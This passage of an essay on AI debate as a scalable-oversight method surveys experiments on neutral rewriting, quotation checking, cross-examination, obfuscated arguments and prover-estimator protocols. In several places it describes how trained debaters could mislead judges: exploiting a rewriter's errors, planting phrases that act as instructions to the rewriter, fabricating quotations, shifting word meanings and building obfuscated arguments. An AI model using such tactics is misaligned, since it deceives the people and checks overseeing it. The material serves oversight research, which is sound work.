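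The rewrite does not fix the most misleading feature of the original. The debater left out that 17.5% of patients responded to each treatment, so the longer responses on A occurred in a minority of patients no larger than the one on B. The SPIIN rewriters added missing results like this one. A debate rewriter who did so would be arguing for the other side, so the opponent has to supply them.

### Wikipedia's neutrality rules as a house style

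A rewriter needs a definition of neutral writing, and Wikipedia has a detailed one. Under its "neutral point of view" policy, editors should avoid stating opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, avoid stating facts as opinions, prefer nonjudgmental language, and indicate how prominent opposing views are.

Some of these rules would be awkward to apply in a debate. Almost everything there is contested, so a rewriter who followed them literally would have to put "the debater claims" before almost every sentence. That would do little harm if both sides got the same treatment. Indicating the prominence of opposing views would do more harm, because it would tell the judge which side most experts support.

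Researchers have used Wikipedia's edits to automate this kind of rewriting. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) introduced a collection of 180,000 biased sentences, each paired with an editor's neutral version. In its example headline, the politician John McCain is "exposed" as unprincipled. If "exposed" is changed to "described", the headline still reports the accusation but no longer presupposes that it is true. This is an improvement in an encyclopedia, but in a debate about whether the accusation is true, the same edit would remove the main claim of the debater arguing that it is.

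Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked GPT-4 to neutralize 200 of these biased passages under four different sets of instructions. GPT-4 deleted 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors deleted, but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. It also added about eight words per passage, excluding very common ones, while editors added between one and two. Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped. With the best of these instructions, 47% of its deletions matched the editors', but it deleted only 67% of the words they deleted.

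Casual readers may not notice the excess. In a further test, 147 people recruited online judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's about 70% of the time. A checker for debates should therefore compare the rewrite's claims with the original's instead of asking whether the rewrite sounds fair.

The GPT-4 model in these tests dates from early 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better. Even so, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy on March 20, 2026, against using language models to write articles. The policy also forbids using them to rewrite articles, except for translation and basic copyedits that a person reviews. Even for copyedits, it warns that models can "change the meaning of the text", according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

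### How a rewriter can go wrong

A capable rewriter may repair a bad argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the judge must present each argument in its strongest form, but may not add new arguments and may include an unstated assumption only if the debater's words clearly and necessarily imply it. A rewriter under similar instructions would have to decide, sentence by sentence, what counts as implied.

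Making an assumption explicit can help the honest side. In the dispute about the lease, the polished argument relied on clause 15 applying to a third-floor flat, but never said so. A rewriter who stated this assumption would show the judge what to check. But adding a plausible reason why the clause applied would help the wrong side win with an argument that nobody had made.

Rewriting can also easily distort stated confidence. One of the Wikipedia passages said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The human editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim, while GPT-4 produced "claims to treat" under one set of instructions and "provides services" under another. Each of the three rewrites expresses a different level of commitment. A house style could preserve this information by requiring debaters to state their confidence as a number, which the rewriter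 would copy unchanged. However, a judge could still give too much weight to a debater who always wrote 99%.

A rewriter may also drop a step it cannot follow. "Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions" calls for a rewriter weaker than the system it rephrases, presumably because people can trust a weaker model more. But debate is meant for questions on which the debaters know more than the judge, and a weak rewriter may cut an unfamiliar inference as a digression. A stronger rewriter would follow more of the argument, but developers would have to trust a second powerful model. Letting debaters object to a rewrite would catch some omissions, as long as they didn't use their objections for more rhetoric.

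Checking a rewrite is much easier when software can do it. Mahbub and Feng also restyled programs, ran each original and its rewrite on the same tests, and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed. Their judges generally became more accurate. No comparable test exists for an argument in ordinary prose, so the checker is another reader, who can make the same mistakes as the rewriter.

Finally, a rewriting model may preserve text like its own more faithfully than other text. It may copy a familiar sentence almost unchanged but rework an unfamiliar one, which is then more likely to lose part of its meaning. Using the same model as rewriter and judge adds a further risk. In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations attached to two answers. The three stronger judges became more inclined to pick the rival's answer, which was the correct one, when their own writing accompanied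 it. A judge that reads both sides in its own style cannot favour either for its style, but it may find both more convincing than it should.

### Training debaters against the rewriter

All of these experiments used text whose writers did not know about the rewriter. A debater trained with a judge that sees only rewritten arguments would adapt to the rewriter, because its reward would depend on both the rewriter and the judge. Training would favour whatever still persuades the judge after rewriting.

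Part of this change would be welcome. Debaters would have no reason to use words like "remarkable", and an honest debater would learn to write sentences that rewriting leaves intact. But debaters would then try to win through what the rewriter keeps, including which facts they select and how many supporting reasons they give.

Debaters could also learn during training to exploit the rewriter's mistakes. If the rewriter tends to drop "perhaps", a debater can hedge a claim that it cannot defend, and the judge will read it as a plain statement. If the rewriter repairs arguments, a debater can leave out its weakest step, and the rewriter may supply a better one. A debater could also include phrases that work as instructions to the rewriter. Errors that are rare in ordinary text could therefore become common in the arguments of trained debaters, just as debaters can steer an argument towards the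 few questions that a judge gets wrong.

"Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions" avoids this problem with a rule against training AI systems on feedback from users who read rewritten output. In debate training, the judge's verdict is the reward, so following the rule would mean rewriting arguments only in evaluation or in use after training. Debaters would still learn rhetoric from the judge's verdicts during training, but they would not have practised getting it past the rewriter.

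Developers who train with a rewriter could keep a different one in reserve and switch to it later. If wrong answers won noticeably less often after the switch, the debaters had probably learned to exploit the first rewriter. The essay also sketches a way to test defences against persuasion. A fixed, weaker model stands in for the human, and a stronger model is trained to steer it towards chosen outcomes. Running this with and without a rewriter would show how much persuasion gets through. The essay cautions that the stronger model would probably find inputs that work on the weaker model but look nothing like normal conversation. Such inputs often depend on exact wording, so rephrasing might destroy many of them, and the test could then make rewriting look more effective than it would be against an ordinary misleading argument.

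## Debates limited to evidence and verified quotations

Some experiments remove most or all of the debaters' prose, leaving little or nothing to rewrite. Debaters instead have to win by showing the judge parts of an image or a text. They cannot invent this evidence, but they still choose which parts the judge sees.

### Revealing an image pixel by pixel

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the debaters made no verbal arguments. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that the judge could not see. Each named a digit, one correctly and one falsely, and they then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. They could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random stroke pixels, and the debater whose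 digit it rated more likely won.

The debaters were search programs that tested 10,000 continuations on the judge itself before each move, so they could exploit its errors about as well as any trained debater.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar keeps to one digit | Debate, liar may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The percentages show how often the judge reached the right digit. In the version where the liar had to keep to one digit, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest debater had to win all nine. In the other version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

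Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to a claim. An honest debater who knows the opponent says the digit is a 3 can pick the pixels that fit a 3 worst. With four pixels and no commitment, debate improved on random pixels by only 11.5 points.

Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. A format that admits only positive evidence makes it hard to show that something is missing, and Irving and colleagues think this is why these lies worked. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not permit this.

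### Choosing sentences from a passage

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) did something similar with text, using English reading exams written for students in China. For each possible answer, a program wrote nothing itself but picked the sentences from the passage that would make a question-answering model most confident in that answer.

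In one test, people saw a single genuine sentence from a passage, chosen to support one of four answers, without the rest of the passage or a sentence chosen for any other answer. When the supported answer was right, sentences picked by the best program raised the share of people choosing it from 52.5% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share nearly doubled, from 15.8% to 31.1%.

In another test, people saw sentences chosen for all four answers, about a fifth of the passage in total. They answered correctly up to 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage and 52.5% for people who read none of it. Competition between the programs may not explain this result, because readers scored 73.5% when a person picked out relevant sentences without favouring any answer.

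Even under this strict format, programs could still exploit the judge model. Some programs tested every sentence on the model directly, while others learned to predict how it would react. On one of the two exams, people chose the answer a program supported 38.4% of the time when it tested sentences directly, and up to 42.0% of the time when it used predictions. Perez and colleagues suggest that direct testing sometimes found sentences that swayed the model for reasons a person would not accept.

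### How quotation checking works

Most later experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers keep the questions that careful readers answer correctly but hurried readers often get wrong. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of several thousand words, then one argues for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. In most of these experiments, the judge cannot see the story.

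*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a quotation checker. A debater puts tags around each quotation. A program then looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Checking is worthwhile because critics trained in Google DeepMind's debate experiments fabricated quotations. But some model judges believed unverified quotations despite the marks.

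A match shows that the words appear in the story in that order, but not who says them, whether the speaker is lying, or whether the next sentence retracts them. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also accept a character's question, "You killed him?", quoted as the statement "You killed him."

Length limits prevent debaters from pasting in the whole story. Khan and colleagues gave each debater up to 150 words in each of three rounds and gave consultants 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. They set these limits partly because their model judges favoured longer arguments, including weaker ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 of quotation. In its debates between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average.

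Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone, and much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. This comes close to a direct test of removing rhetoric, and the result favours removing it. But debaters' arguments can contain false statements about the story as well as rhetoric, and the quotations-only format removed both. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they considered them more natural for human readers.

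### Debates about stories

The first two QuALITY debate experiments found no benefit from arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with one to three excerpts. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half of the total, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments.

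The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per answer. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with excerpts only and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Later studies hid the story from the judge completely and added consultancy as a comparison. In "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts", the human debaters and judges came mostly from a university debating team. Unlike the others, "Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy" trained its debaters on a judge's verdicts.

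| Study | Debaters | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | People | 90 seconds | 68–72%, depending on question type | Not tested |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | 5 minutes per verdict | 72% | Not tested |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | None | 84% | 74% |
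| Same study | GPT-4 | People | None | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | None | 88% | 78% |
| Same study | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | None | 76% | 54% |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* | Trained Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | None | 77% | 68% |

Several differences could explain why the early studies found no benefit. Their judges could look at the story, so they needed the arguments less. In the first study, the writers never saw what the other side had written. Some judges also stopped reading the arguments after being misled by them. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or began to later. Neither study had a consultancy condition, so neither could detect an advantage of debate over one-sided advice.

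Another proposed explanation is that the debates in "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" were longer, more flexible and interactive. Interaction is probably not the main reason, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

The debaters' skill also seems to matter. In 2023, GPT-4 did no better in debate than in consultancy. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy look better. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did.

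Accuracy alone can hide how badly a consultancy misleads judges. The 2023 study scored each judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the session. Ending the session immediately at 50% would score −1. Judges of human consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, while judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges spent longer on consultancies than on debates, and after consultancies they were too often confident in a wrong answer.

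The researchers attributed only 8% of wrong verdicts in debates between people, about two debates, to rhetoric and style. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the honest side had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of their debate errors. These figures suggest that rhetoric is a minor problem once judges have verified quotations to rely on, but they may understate its effect because judges who respond to style do not necessarily know or say so.

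In "Training Language Models to Win Debates", training made debaters rely more on evidence. The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words than the version before debate training, and judges became about four percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in a similar way quoted less, although that result was barely statistically significant. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speech repeated quotations from their first.

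The same study found little sign that debaters helped the judge by answering each other. When the judge read speeches for both answers but neither speaker had seen the other's, accuracy was 75%, against 77% in debate. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from the judge seeing the evidence for both sides together. Either the debaters were poor at refutation or the judge made little use of it.

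### A genuine quotation used misleadingly

Refutation should matter most when a quotation is genuine but misleading. In one story from the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship has trapped a group of people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

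The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship, which says that its masters will be "displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition." The writer then argues that the ship has several masters, that they want their captives unharmed, and that this is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation would pass any check, and the writer defending the right answer quotes the same line.

The counter-argument quotes another line from the ship, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This gives the masters a motive unrelated to a bounty. A judge who sees both quotations has good reason to reject the bounty-hunter explanation. Without the second quotation, the judge has to decide how plausible the writer's interpretation sounds.

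Another part of the counter-argument is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This may be the best argument against the wrong answer, but no quotation can prove it, just as the honest debaters in the digit game could not reveal a blank pixel. A search tool could confirm that the phrase "bounty hunter" never appears, but the story might still describe bounty hunters in other words.

An honest debater can answer a misleading quotation only if the text contains a reply and the debater finds it. In 26% of the debate errors that Khan and colleagues examined, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Consultancy is worse because no opposing debater is looking for a reply. In 74% of its errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. When a consultant produces no contrary quotation, the judge cannot tell whether none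 exists or the consultant is withholding one.

Stricter rules could help with some misleading quotations. The checker could name the speaker of each quotation, or show the sentences before and after it, which would reveal a nearby condition or denial that the quotation leaves out. This would not have helped with the alien ship if the reply came many pages later.

### Claims with cited sources

Verified quotations work well when all the evidence is in one short text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a looser format in which GPT-4o argued over whether 121 claims about COVID-19 were true, citing sources that the researchers had given it. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each gave an initial and a final verdict.

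| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate was clearly better than consultancy for judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges, the difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. When a consultant argued for the wrong verdict to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right verdict only 49.3% of the time.

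A citation protects the judge less than a verified quotation does, because it gives only the claimed source, and the judge still depends on the debater's account of what that source found. The debaters had not been trained to exploit this weakness. Two language models classified the debaters' methods of persuasion and found appeals to conflicting evidence in 67% of cases and very little emotional persuasion. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people who already have opinions, but not that citations would restrain a debater trained to win.

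Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, using only model judges, to see whether their approach carried over to another subject.

### How much depends on hiding the text

In the QuALITY experiments with the best results, the judge's main handicap was not having read the story. A quotation gives such a judge some of the missing text, which any competent reader can understand. Real supervisors may instead have all the documents but be unable to follow them.

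Debate did much worse when Khan and colleagues tried it without hidden text. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate on nine of ten sets of test questions than a model answering without a debate. They also found no improvement when a weaker model, Claude 2, judged debates between GPT-4 debaters. They recommend hidden text partly because it forces the judge to rely on the debate.

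These were early models without debate training, so later models may not fail in the same way. The evidence from other researchers is mixed. "Training Language Models to Win Debates" notes that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found similar benefits on reading comprehension but could not reproduce them on other kinds of task. It also cites George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 could supervise stronger debaters on knowledge questions.

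The stories are also easier to quote from than most bodies of evidence. They are short, and the researchers selected questions on which careful readers agreed. The judges of the 2023 debates had almost no prior opinion. In 91% of the debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. In a dispute about a scientific literature, each side might have hundreds of genuine quotations to choose from, and the judge would see very few of them because of the limit on quotation.

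Irving and colleagues describe a case in which quotation would not be enough. Two debaters disagree about a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long. One says a lemma is wrong, and the other replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Software could verify that both quoted the proof accurately, but the judge does not know what most of the words mean. The honest debater would have to explain them, which a format limited to quotations does not allow.

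## OpenAI's debates built from short claims

A judge who does not know what the words in a proof mean needs an explanation, which a debater can use to mislead. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI worked on this problem in the second half of 2019. After trying debates in which the judge saw only limited quotations from a text, the team settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* because they involve concepts unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge must decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts.

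It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice exactly fills the space that the cube took up below the surface.

People played the debaters. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a worse answer and could be as devious as they liked. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a lead of a few points over a comparison condition.

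### Evasion in free text

At first, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. Online workers judged the transcripts, but many rushed. The debates were still unreliable even when the judges were smart, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour.

The honest debater could not keep the debate on the flaw in the other side's argument. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to take control. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters could also break a problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown.

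Neutral rewriting would not have helped much, because an evasive question is still evasive in plain language. Closer reading may not help either. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Only the physicists can tell which alleged mistake to look into.

### The replacement rules

The team replaced free text with a series of rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

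1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. The argument can have at most 250 characters (about 40 words), including the claim or objection that it supports.
2. Both then object to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can make any number of objections, to single claims or to the way the claims fit together, in at most 250 characters altogether.
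3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a fixed depth.
5. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

In the tests, the dishonest debater chose which challenged objection to pursue, so that the rules had to work even with an unhelpful choice.

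The judge reads the earlier rounds only for context and assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge can therefore decide the debate on evidence of a lie, and can accept anything both sides agree on. This means the judge doesn't have to weigh two whole cases against each other, a task in which presentation would probably matter most. But Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty might not reward a model in training for becoming somewhat more honest.

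### One round on the ice cube

Suppose the dishonest debater adapts an argument from the physics debates: "The water level rises. (1) As the ice melts, the trapped air escapes. (2) Without the air, the ice sinks lower. (3) Its displacement therefore increases."

The honest debater writes: "The level stays the same. (1) A floating object displaces its own weight of water. (2) The air weighs almost nothing. (3) So the melted ice fills the space the cube took up under water."

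The honest debater then objects that the displacement cannot increase, because losing the air hardly changes the weight. Conceding this would leave the dishonest debater with no reason for the water to rise, so they challenge it. If there are no other objections, the next round is only about whether the displacement increases. A judge might be able to decide that question even if they could not follow a lecture on buoyancy.

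In the new round, however, the dishonest debater can reply that more of the ice is now under water. This is true.

### Short claims with two meanings

The phrase "its displacement" can refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.

| Meaning of "its displacement" | Does it increase when the air escapes? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily, because water can take the place of the air |
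| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

The dishonest argument works only if a single meaning has a "yes" in both columns, and neither meaning does. But the debater can wait to see what the opponent attacks and then choose the convenient meaning.

The character limit makes this trick hard to expose. Barnes and colleagues found that "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings, depending on whether it referred to volume or weight, and to water or air. A judge cannot simply penalise vague claims, because an honest debater with 250 characters has to be vague too. The honest debater can explain that the meaning has changed, but the explanation uses up space and is hard to follow, and in practice it did not work reliably. Rules that made it harder to dodge a question had therefore also made it easier to exploit an undefined term. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem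 to be much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

The team's answer was cross-examination, which relies on developers' ability to save a copy of an AI system. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote "its displacement", whether the phrase refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The question and the answer can each have up to 200 characters. The copy has no information about which part of its argument is under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack.

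If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to water level. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The honest debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge any contradictory answers. A copy could also refuse to give a clear answer. The researchers hoped showing the judge the refusal would be enough, but thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

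Cross-examination takes little of the judge's time, because the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to present. Human debaters can also question each other, but they remember everything that has happened since the original statement. For its experiments with people, the team therefore devised substitutes, such as having a teammate answer after seeing only the earlier part of the debate.

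Irving and colleagues had shown that, in an idealised model, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Training with cross-examination could be unstable, because each debater must be consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of the same model.

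Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe further changes that the team had made by December 2020:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| True claims with a misleading overall implication | Debaters can argue about which answer the claims support when taken together |
| A debater who keeps returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the debater's score |
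| Overstated probabilities | Debaters receive a score for accuracy instead of a win or a loss |
| Careless judges | Judges must pass a test of attention and reasoning, but get at least one easy physics question wrong |

The payment favours the honest debater, who can recover the cost by reaching a real mistake.

The scoring rule discourages one kind of false confidence without changing anyone's tone. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99% looks better than one who says 98% whenever the claim turns out to be true, and so wins 98 debates in 100. Under a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of those 98 debates but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two, so exaggerating lowers a debater's average score.

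A debater can still fit rhetoric into 250 characters. Barnes told Filan that monitors could watch for suspicious persuasion, and that the rules could forbid political arguments or particular types of rhetoric. The physics debates did not test either idea.

Neither write-up gives the percentage of correct verdicts under any version of the rules, so it is unclear how close the team came to its 90% target. The rules were also demanding for honest debaters. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a public appeal from August 2020, offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months.

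### Errors that neither debater can find

The rules assume that an honest debater who knows a conclusion is wrong can find the faulty step. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to go equally far from both, or else someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue that one pipe squirted farther by using Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say why.

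Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose F is false and A is another statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater supports F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then support each claim with two more, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. An honest debater who picks a claim at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

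Changing the style cannot solve this problem, because each claim can already be short, plain and unemotional, and nearly all of them are true. A neutral rewriter would faithfully reproduce the argument, and a word limit would only spread it over more rounds. Cross-examination does not help either, because the dishonest debater can answer clearly and consistently without knowing where the mistake is.

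The judge cannot reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. The researchers partly planned two honest physics arguments and had written around 30 claims for each with less than half of the argument worked out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, and the researchers thought this was probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater could say that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument.

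One possible reply is to debate whether an argument looks deliberately obscure. But an expert may recognise such an argument only from experience with similar problems, and may be unable to justify that intuition to the judge. There is also limited evidence that obfuscation is a general problem. Barnes told Filan that the team had written and looked over a number of these arguments, but had not firmly established by experiment that the strategy works.

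Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when checking claims at random would reveal a flaw. The argument must therefore be small enough to check, or so well supported that its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its claims were wrong.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol in which the opponent does not need to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judges whether the probability was wrong.

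The prover's reward in that round is a(o − p), where p is the estimator's probability, o is 1 if the person accepts the subclaim and 0 if not, and a is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if "too high". The estimator receives the negative of this amount. Earlier rounds reward the prover for finding inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities, but these rewards count for less.

Suppose one of a prover's ten subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from a flaw it cannot find.

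The estimator contributes only numbers, so it cannot use rhetoric. But the prover chooses the wording of every subclaim, so a judge who responds to wording could still favour the prover.

The protocol's guarantee that honest provers can win holds only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not produce large doubts about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the majority disappears only if at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one mistake would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

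Long chains of reasoning can be very unstable. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is a 37% chance that all of them are right. An honest debater with no stable way to make a correct argument may therefore lose. Wrong arguments still lose on average, whether or not they are stable, so instability hurts honest debaters.

The guarantee also limits how many subclaims the prover can make at once. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original 2025 paper's definition of stability.

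Li and colleagues let the opponent either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses at once, or select a subclaim for further debate. In the example with two thirds of the studies, a prover who is lying about the majority must be lying about at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies, so picking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. Over three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the prover. Checking every branch of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each step would mean examining 970,299 of them.

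Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. Handling more delicate arguments would require a further assumption about how people judge.

### Letting the two sides agree

In all of these protocols, the debaters oppose each other. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead told two models to work out the right answer together. The questions were difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the models had initially answered correctly. In each of up to five turns, both models identified the crux of their disagreement, reconsidered the evidence, and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. In the comparison debates, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

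| Method | Average accuracy of two weak judges |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Two separate arguments, no interaction | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The advantage depended on how strong the judge was. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict, while weaker judges find it easier to check an agreement.

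There may have been little checking. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the weak judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the stronger model's first answer would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly higher than with disagreement resolution, but a supervisor would need to know which model was stronger.

This gives a model little chance to win over the judge with rhetoric, but the judge also offers little protection when both models settle on a wrong answer, an outcome Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". They assumed that the models would follow instructions and reason reliably, and did not train them on the judge's verdicts. The OpenAI team, by contrast, always had one debater trying to deceive the judge.

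## Google DeepMind's trained debaters under word limits

OpenAI's physics debates used human debaters, so those experiments could not show what a model would learn to do under a character limit. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models through debate and examined the transcripts. Their main format restriction limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, so the transcripts show what kinds of judge exploitation are possible at that length.

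### The solver, the critic and the judge

One model played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, and each solution ended in a final answer. It could reason privately in either role, and the judge saw only the finished text.

The debating model was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers did not update the judge during training, so any weakness a debater found would remain.

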